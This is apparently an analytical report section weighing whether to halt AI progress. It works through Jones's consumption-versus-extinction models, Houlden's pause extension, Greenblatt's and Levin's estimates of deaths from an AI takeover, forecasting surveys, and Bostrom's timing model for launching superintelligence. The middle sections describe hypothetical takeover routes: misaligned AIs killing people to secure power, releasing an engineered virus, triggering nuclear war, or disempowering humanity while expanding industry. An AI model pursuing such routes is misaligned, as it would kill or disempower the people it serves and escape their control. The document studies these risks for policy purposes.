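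In an earlier paper on the choice of pace, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. How much risk is worth taking depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ, the curvature of utility. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so doubling consumption adds the same utility however rich people are. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

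In Jones's simple model, AI carries an annual extinction risk δ for as long as it runs, and people should keep running it until a year of life is worth g / δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g / δ is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

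- At γ = 1, this takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
- At γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years and a 57% rise in consumption, with a 4% chance of extinction.
- At γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

If the annual risk is 2%, g / δ is 5. That is below six, so nobody should switch the AI on at any of these curvatures.

In Jones's richer model, people face the extinction risk once rather than continuously. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI brings either 10% growth or immediate infinite consumption (a "singularity"), and it may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff in each cell is the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting.

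| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The low numbers come from a ceiling on the utility of a year of life, as the case of γ = 2 shows. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. If a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption makes each year at most one sixth better. Ordinary growth would slowly bring people close to 7 anyway. The discounted value of the future is then 325 units without AI and 350 with a singularity, so the break-even risk of extinction is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

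Longer lives have no such ceiling. They add years of life and extinction takes them away, so the two trade off directly. Halving the death rate raises the value of the singularity from 350 units to 467 and the cutoff to 30%. Lives of 1,400 years, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers, would raise both much further.

Jones also tried discounting the future much less. At γ = 2, this lowered the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction carries more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because the extra years of life for everyone, including people born later, outweigh nearly everything else. Less discounting therefore doesn't always favour caution, at least when births continue at the same rate and longer lives mean a larger population.

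### Which curvature is right?

Jones prefers γ of 2 or more, a range macroeconomists also commonly use. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for a singularity, which he finds unappealing.

Lashkari's slides contain evidence against Jones's γ of 2. In Jones's framework, the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life equals γ, the curvature of utility, plus about one sixth. Studies put that elasticity at 0.5 to 1, which implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. A γ of 2 would require an elasticity of about 2.2. If the lower curvature held at every level of income, the tolerable risk would be very large, and a halt that gave up AI's benefits for good would be hard to justify in this framework.

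The elasticity studies measure how people behave at today's incomes, though, so they cannot show whether someone a thousand times richer would still gain much from consuming more, or whether utility has a ceiling at consumption levels nobody has reached. For a decision about AI, the choice between γ = 1 and γ = 2 is partly a judgement that no present data settles.

### Delay instead of refusal

The cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so they apply directly to a permanent halt. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 10% chance that an explosion ends in extinction, a permanent halt is worthwhile if AI only raises growth, because the 10% risk is above the 4.9% cutoff. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 29% and a permanent halt is no longer worthwhile.

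A one-year halt gives up much less. Under the same assumptions, it loses about 0.2% of the value of survival if AI only raises growth, and about 0.9% if AI also halves the death rate. To break even, the halt has to remove about 2% of the extinction risk in the first case and 8% in the second, before counting any direct cost. The example's avertable share of 50% is well above both.

Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, explicitly added pausing to Jones's simple model. He first added 2% growth in the years when the AI is off, since Jones had assumed none. This cut the optimal number of years to run the AI from 37 to 15 when utility is nearly logarithmic, but changed it only modestly when utility is more strongly curved.

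He then considered a six-month pause that lowers the AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30%. In most of his cases the pause lost around 0.4% of the value of the future. It helped only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%, and the largest gain was 3.27%. One reason for the losses is that the pause has little risk to reduce. At γ = 2, Jones's rule has the AI run for about five years in this setting, for a total risk of about 5%, and cutting that by a tenth removes only about half a percentage point.

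Houlden also asked how long the best pause would be if each year of pausing lowered the risk by 10% or 20%. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years under weak curvature or low discounting, and none under stronger curvature. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had made it return a local optimum, and that the corrected code gives non-zero pauses in some cases. The original finding that strong curvature rules out pausing is therefore unreliable. In his model, the risk also falls automatically as time passes, but Houlden expects a pause to make AI safer only if people invest in safety work during it. He also notes that a pause might show whether the AI is dangerous at all, which his model leaves out.

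### Deaths that count the same, and catastrophes without deaths

In both of Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risk worth accepting, and Lashkari raises the same question. Adding one future generation partly addresses this and cuts the threshold for a halt to a third.

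Jones also uses a single probability for each risk. Lashkari suggests that people who distrust any one estimate might choose the action that does best under the worst probability they find plausible. Someone who thought the extinction risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% would then act as though it were 10%. At that risk, the halt is worthwhile in every row of the threshold table, although a risk of 0.01% would not justify it in the baseline row. The decision therefore depends heavily on which probabilities people accept as plausible, and the rule can justify acting against any risk if they accept a high enough one.

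Jones's model leaves out catastrophes that people survive. Lashkari lists mass unemployment from automation, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. In the model, a person is either alive, with a full stream of future consumption, or dead, with none. If AI took control of the world but kept people comfortable, their consumption might rise, and the takeover would then count as a gain.

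## A takeover that leaves survivors: Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

The valuations so far put a price on people dying, but an AI takeover could also leave most people alive and powerless.

The simplest outcome is extinction. AIs might cover the planet with factories and power plants until it was too hot to live on. Permanent disempowerment need not kill many people. AIs might seize power with little bloodshed and then feed and house everyone, but make every important decision and leave people no way to take power back. A recoverable catastrophe could be much deadlier. An AI might release an engineered virus during a failed bid for power and kill a billion people. Governments might then shut it down and rebuild.

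The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent. If future people count, the peaceful takeover is probably far worse than the virus, because humanity never recovers from it. Counting only deaths would make the virus a disaster and the takeover no loss at all.

### How a takeover could kill people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, and that it would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

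His definitions affect both numbers. AIs that gain power by trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals don't count as taking over. Deaths include forced changes that a person would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain to approve of the AIs. Extinction means every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. An extinction 200 years from now would hardly change a valuation that counts only people alive today, since at present lifespans they would all have died already.

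AIs might kill many people during a takeover to make success more likely or to hold on to power afterwards, and failed attempts could also kill many. A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because human resistance is a greater threat to it. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. He guesses that it would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Industrial expansion is the largest cause of extinction in Greenblatt's estimate. Once AIs control the world, they or their successors might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for energy and materials. People would die as a side effect unless the AIs had a reason to keep them alive.

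AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition. People feature heavily in AI training, so misaligned AIs could end up with goals specifically about people. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. He estimates an 8% chance that these motives cause many deaths, including a 4% chance that they cause extinction.

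### Why a very small motive might be enough

Whether industrial expansion kills everyone depends partly on how much the AIs would have to give up to prevent this, which Greenblatt argues is very little. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he suggests that AIs could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. He expects the pause to last probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space.

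An AI might therefore spare people even if its motive to do so is very weak. The motive could come from the AI's own values, or from others who would reward the AI for keeping people alive, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

A weak motive to spare people would do little to protect them during the takeover itself, when killing them might decide whether the AIs win. It could also fail during industrial expansion, because an impatient AI might care a great deal about a month's delay, and several competing AIs might be unable to agree to slow down. An AI might also never act on the motive, as people and organisations rarely do well at things they care about only slightly.

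Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a weak motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, which implies about a 70% chance of a sufficient motive. He also gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome some of the obstacles, and some chance that AIs don't want rapid expansion at all. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

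### How the parts combine

Greenblatt does not show every step from these parts to his totals, but treating the causes as independent gives nearly the same totals. The chances of extinction in the table are his. The last column is calculated from his other figures, and its bottom entry assumes that "many deaths" means about three-quarters of people die.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share killed otherwise |
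|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 21% |
| AIs that want people dead or changed | 4% | 3% |

The chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%, so the chance of extinction is about 22%, close to his 25%. If people avoid extinction, the share who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, so 36% die. Expected deaths are then 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.36, or about 50%. This is an average over very different outcomes, so a typical takeover would not necessarily kill half of humanity.

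Greenblatt later raised his estimates in the comments, putting the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35% and the chance that it causes something like extinction at about 25%. If his other estimates stay the same, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32% and expected deaths to about 57%.

### Would AIs care at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, they answer "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that most slightly human-like preferences would not lead an AI to give people a slightly nice future.

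Yudkowsky also thinks an AI would not spare Earth merely because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that wanted all the Sun's light, leaving Earth its share would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would refuse to do. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, grants that people still keep horses that have no economic use, because some people like horses. But he considers making an AI care about people in that way a big alignment problem that nobody seems on track to solve.

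A commenter on Greenblatt's notes makes the same objection with an analogy to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly prefers a universe with people in it might still prefer one more galaxy to keeping them. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much it could do with that billionth. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

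Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether advanced AIs would have preferences of this kind. Greenblatt thinks they could arise without much deliberate effort, since people have them. His critics answer that people are a single example and may not be representative, because human values developed under very different conditions from AI training.

The death toll depends heavily on how likely AIs are to care even a little about humans. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%, while another commenter puts it at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, industrial expansion would kill most people in almost nine takeovers out of ten, and expected deaths would rise above 80%.

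Paul Christiano's view is closer to Greenblatt's. He wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of causing billions of deaths. He still distinguishes loss of control from mass death. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and quoted him as writing that "most people could die" if that happened.

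### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin agrees with some of Greenblatt's approach but expects an AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can keep deaths low, but deaths jump once they fail. An AI that could kill billions could probably kill everyone many times over, so stopping halfway would require an unusual mix of ability and restraint. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, the great majority of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

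Levin's figures are:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of AIs keeping a tiny number of people alive as if in a zoo
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

He then estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. This figure equals (29 + 4) / 37, so it follows if takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of people die in the middle group. Takeovers that killed almost nobody would then be in the other 63%, and counting them as takeovers would lower the 89%. So part of his disagreement with Greenblatt may be about what counts as a takeover.

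Most human coups kill few people, which is some evidence that an AI takeover would too. Greenblatt finds this moderately persuasive, but commenters object that coup leaders usually need people to rule and trade with, while an AI with enough robots would not. One commenter suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war, which would hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

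### Forecasts of large death tolls and of extinction

Forecasters have also given separate probabilities for extinction and for very large death tolls. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions). Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the results for AI.

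The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answered a similar question about catastrophe in May and June 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The summary includes no extinction forecast.

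| Median forecast for AI | Over 10% die, by 2030 | Over 10% die, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 2% | not given |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 10% | not given |

In 2022, the experts gave extinction by 2100 a quarter of the probability they gave catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave it about a sixth. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe would most likely leave survivors. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing people in very remote places would take a lot of resources and that an AI would have little reason to do it.

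We can apply the decision rule to these forecasts. On Jones's baseline, the reference halt is worthwhile once the expected share of humanity killed is above 0.017%. Suppose that catastrophes short of extinction kill exactly 10% of people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. The 2022 expert figures for 2100 then imply expected deaths of 3% + 0.1 × 9%, or 3.9% of humanity. The superforecasters' figures imply about 0.6%, which is still over 30 times the threshold.

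The shorter horizon matters more for a halt now, and over that horizon the forecasts support different decisions. By the same method, the 2026 experts' figures for 2030 imply deaths of at least 0.1% of humanity with rapid progress and 0.008% with slow progress, so the halt passes in the first case but might fail in the second. The superforecasters' figures for 2030 imply only about 0.001%, but they date from 2022. No group forecast the effect of a halt or the risk from an intelligence explosion alone.

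A takeover with survivors can fall outside both kinds of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse to a tiny economy or fewer than a million people that lasted at least a million years. Greenblatt thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the takeover catastrophes he expects, because he thinks the economy would grow and AIs would keep some people alive. The two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a broader question about the next thousand years that also counted large population declines and very low well-being.

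Other surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, including the survey of AI researchers with medians of 5% and 10%. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on these risks, asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 25%. One attendee put extinction below 10% but disempowerment much higher, and others said they would not count a loss of control if human values still shaped the future. Treating the 25% as the chance that everyone dies would therefore overstate expected deaths, perhaps severalfold.

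### What the death toll does to the threshold

If only the present generation counts, the loss is proportional to f, the share of people who die. The threshold is then C / (a × q × f × 120), with costs in years of output. The table keeps q at 0.1 and a at 0.5, and treats q as the chance of a catastrophe with exactly the death toll shown.

| Share of people who die | D in years of output | Threshold, halt costs 1% of a year's output | Threshold, halt costs 10% |
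|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 60 |
| 89%, Levin's figure | 107 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 53 |
| 50%, Greenblatt's figure | 60 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| 10% | 12 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.3%, as in Covid-19 | 0.36 | 1 in 1.8 | never worthwhile |

If an explosion would kill half of people instead of everyone, the probability of an explosion needed to justify halting only doubles. It rises tenfold if the explosion would kill 10%, and more than 300-fold for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. Someone who expected nothing worse than another Covid-19 should halt only if an explosion is more likely than not, even at the low reference cost. Counting the lost output from such a pandemic, nearly 4% of a year's GDP in the United States, would lower that threshold only slightly.

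### What the survivors lose

The table gives survivors a loss of zero. They might even be richer after a takeover than they are now, but they would lose the power to change their laws, decide what to build or preserve, and protect themselves if the AIs stopped wanting them around.

Governments have no standard price for this loss, because people make no everyday choices that would reveal one. Workers don't accept higher wages in return for a slightly higher chance that humanity loses control, and individuals can't pay to avoid that risk themselves. People have risked death to escape conquest and slavery, but those usually brought violence and hardship too, so it is hard to tell how much people valued control alone. Researchers could ask people what they would pay, but the answers might vary enormously. In an informal online poll with only 21 answers, about 80% of respondents did not consider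 disempowerment to be doom.

The missing price can be written as w, the loss to each survivor as a fraction of the loss from dying. The damage is then

D = 120 × (f + (1 − f) × w)

If half of people die, raising w from 0 to 0.2 raises D from 60 years of output to 72, and the threshold barely changes. Even if disempowerment were as bad as death (w = 1), D would only double. In a bloodless takeover, f is zero, so D depends entirely on w. At w = 0.1, D is 12 years and the threshold is 1 in 60. At w = 0, there is no loss to avert, so a halt is never worth its cost. In Jones's model, w could be negative. It could also be above 1 if the outcome were worse than death.

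### When the difference changes a decision

Greenblatt thinks people with typical worldviews should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. Even if people survive, they would lose power and the long-run future would probably be much worse.

Greenblatt's conclusion holds for a cheap halt even if we ignore the future. Someone who sees a 5% chance of an explosion should accept a cost of up to 0.27 years of output if a takeover kills 90% of people, and up to 0.075 years if it kills 25%. Both are well above the reference cost of 0.01 years. But a halt that cost 0.15 years of output would be worthwhile at 90% and too expensive at 25%. For an expensive halt, someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today can't rely on Greenblatt's point about the future, so they need to know roughly how many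 people would die.

The same person would also value safety measures differently. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Better defences against engineered viruses might be one example. Halving the death toll of a takeover is worth as much as halving its probability if only deaths count, but less if survivors' loss of control also counts.

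## When the lives at stake could also be lengthened: Bostrom's timing model

The valuations so far mostly assume lives of ordinary length. If superintelligence went well, it might make those lives much longer, and a halt would delay this until too late for many people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs possible gains in lifespan against the risk of death, counting only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people would still die of other causes without superintelligence.

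### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.) He then assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine that holds everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 / 0.0007).

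Suppose that launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives everyone the longer life. Expected remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is better than 40 when

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40 / 60, or about 33%. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, this cutoff would rise to 66.7% and the previous one to 98.6%.

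The 97% depends on giving full weight to years that are centuries away. Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year in many of his models, but he doesn't state what this does to the cutoff. His formulas imply the answer. If people die at a constant rate m and discount at a rate ρ, their remaining life is worth 1 / (m + ρ) discounted years:

- Without superintelligence, it is worth 1 / (0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years.
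- With superintelligence, it is worth 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years.
- The cutoff is therefore 1 − 18.2 / 32.6, or about 44%.

At a 3% discount rate, a life 35 times as long is worth less than twice as much. If success adds only 20 years, discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to about 15%. Bostrom has already counted the chance of dying before the later years arrive, so the 3% reflects only a preference for having good things sooner. For someone without that preference, the undiscounted 97% still applies.

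These cutoffs assume that a takeover kills everyone. Bostrom reads x as the expected share of people who die, so a takeover that leaves survivors counts for less. On his assumptions, he thinks even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be tolerable. If a takeover killed half of people, as Greenblatt estimates, and the survivors lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 700 years. But the survivors would live that long only if the AIs that had seized power gave them the best possible medicine, which is much more than sparing their lives.

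### When the loss turns into a gain

The decision rule near the start of the report left out B, the benefits that a halt gives up. With Bostrom's numbers, B can be larger than everything else in the rule. If an explosion is under way and nobody halts it, people lose their remaining 40 years with probability q and gain a longer life with probability 1 − q. A permanent halt that always works prevents both outcomes. The table gives the net effect of such a halt in years of life per person.

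| Life after a successful launch | Net effect of a permanent halt, q = 10% | Net effect, q = 50% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | −1,220 | −660 | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | −11 | +2 | 44% |
| 60 years | −14 | +10 | 33% |

At q = 10%, the net effect is negative in every row, so a permanent halt is not justified, however likely an explosion is. Stronger evidence of an explosion weakens the case for a permanent halt, because it also makes longer lives more likely to come soon. On these numbers, a permanent halt is justified only if an explosion would probably go very badly, or if the gain in lifespan is small or would come without superintelligence.

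### How long to wait

The choice is usually about when to launch superintelligence, not whether to launch it at all. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Binder (2021) studied a similar trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom cites. In Binder's model, waiting is dangerous because something else, such as a pandemic, might wipe out humanity first. If the risk from launching falls by a tenth of its value each year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait until the launch risk is about 1%.

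Bostrom replaces the background risk of extinction with each person's own risk of dying. A remaining life of 40 years implies a death rate of 2.5% a year (m₀), which falls to 0.07% (m₁) after a successful launch. If r is the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 19%. At that level, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which would reduce their 81% chance of a very long life by about 2 points. People who count only their own years should therefore accept nearly twenty times the risk that Binder's model allows.

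The table gives some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For progress of 1% a year, the paper also gives 14.3 years at an initial risk of 95%. This looks like a misprint, since the formula gives about 31 years.)

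Delays are longest when safety work makes slow but useful progress, because very fast work is soon finished and there is little point in waiting for work that achieves almost nothing. A delay of more than a decade also requires a high initial risk.

The next table keeps progress at 10% a year and adds Bostrom's refinements one at a time.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
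| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people would want the best chance of reaching it, and waiting can improve that chance. At these rates of progress and discounting, the formula implies that waiting is better whenever the risk of catastrophe at launch is above about 34%, however good life afterward would be.

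Risk aversion here means that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the expected number of years is the same. Bostrom uses a mild curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics. Jones's γ of 2 isn't directly comparable because it applies to consumption, not years of life.

The risks that remain at the optimal launch date are large. In the last row, the risk of killing everyone falls from 50% to about 21% before launch, which is still higher than the median in any of the surveys of extinction risk described earlier.

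The best date also depends on age and health. With progress of 10% a year and no discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to launch once the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If only the length of life matters, that person loses nothing by waiting another year and should keep waiting while the risk is falling. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

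### Why the pause should come late

The calculations so far assume that launch risk falls at a constant rate, but Bostrom doubts that it would. Until a very capable system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it, try to fix it, and use it to help with safety work. He expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

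In Bostrom's first scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. Compounded, these rates remove nearly half of the original risk in the first 1.3 years and only another eighth in the next five. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

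Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods ends, so the short pause follows largely from the assumed schedule, which Bostrom supports with plausible reasoning, not data. When he assumes 10% progress instead of 5% in the third period, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% grows from 1.3 to 4.1 years.

The windfall can also be a reason to build capable systems sooner. Suppose they are five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If people could choose when to build them, and the initial risk were 20%, the best plan in the model would be to build them at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

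Bostrom's advice fits badly with an intelligence explosion that is hard to control. By the time of a late pause, AI systems may already be able to cause the catastrophe, and the pause helps only if researchers can study them safely for months. If people halted at the first signs of an explosion instead, researchers would learn less from each month but face less danger. If capabilities were growing fast enough, the window for a late pause might last a few weeks, and people could easily miss it.

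A pause also needs someone to impose it. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks leads are only a few months long. Governments could impose a longer pause, though with a greater risk that it becomes permanent or moves the work into military projects. He also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

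If the initial risk is unknown, people can use test results to decide how long to wait. Bostrom models a system whose risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the scenario with faster progress in the third period, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. The gains are modest because the tests, though they can usually identify a terrible system, can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

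### What a year of delay costs

The loss from a one-year halt can be estimated without the full model. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a one-year halt has to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as it loses. The time new treatments take to reach patients hardly changes this figure, because the halt would push the whole process back by a year.

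The figure counts every death equally. That makes sense if everyone would otherwise live another 1,400 years, because an 80-year-old who dies then loses as many years as a child. If success brought only a few extra years, the required cut would be smaller, since most people who die in a given year are old and had little time left.

The real death rate of 0.75% is less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's timing model. He chose 2.5% to match a remaining life of 40 years, but real deaths come mostly in old age, so the model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. This matters a lot for some of his results. With a death rate of 0.75%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the acceptable launch risk falls from 19% to about 6%. The best delay for an initial risk of 20% then grows from eight months to roughly a decade. (The death rate of people alive today will rise as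 they age, but slowly enough that the delay is still about that long.)

A short halt can therefore be worthwhile even when a permanent one isn't. In the running example, an unhalted explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a halt removes half of that risk. A one-year halt prevents the deaths of 5% of people in expectation. About 0.7% die because of the delay, not counting those who would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The net gain is 4.3% of people, and the action threshold rises only from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 520. A one-year halt would save as many lives as it lost if it removed just 7% of the risk, which is close to the 8% that Jones's model gives when AI halves the death rate.

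This assumes that a false alarm causes no deaths. But if there is no explosion, slower AI progress might still lead to the same medicine eventually, and a halt would delay that by a year as well. Halting would then cause those deaths whether or not an explosion is under way. If the lives of everyone alive are valued at 120 years of output, losing 0.7% of people is equivalent to losing about 0.8 years of output, or 80 times the reference cost. The probability of an explosion needed to justify a halt rises from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 7. Someone who thinks that probability is 5% should support the halt if a false alarm causes no deaths, and oppose it if a false alarm causes as many deaths as halting a real explosion.

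The truth may be somewhere in between, because companies could keep building data centres during a halt and make up some of the lost time afterwards. Fewer people would then die because of a false alarm, but this catching up is the same jump in progress that Bostrom considers dangerous. A shorter halt would also mean fewer deaths. On these assumptions, a one-month halt that removed half of the risk would have a threshold of at most about 1 in 80, but it is hard to see how a month would remove that much.

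### The deal that kills 97% of people

A reader responding to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed a deal in which 97% of people die now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Because Bostrom treats the risk as the expected share of people who die, his simple model ranks this deal equal to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Most people would find the deal horrifying, but the gamble seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while the gamble would probably end humanity. So anyone who shares that concern and rejects the deal should reject the gamble too.

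Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he built the later models partly because the simple one leaves so much out. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. A lottery would also leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else with nothing, which would bother people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

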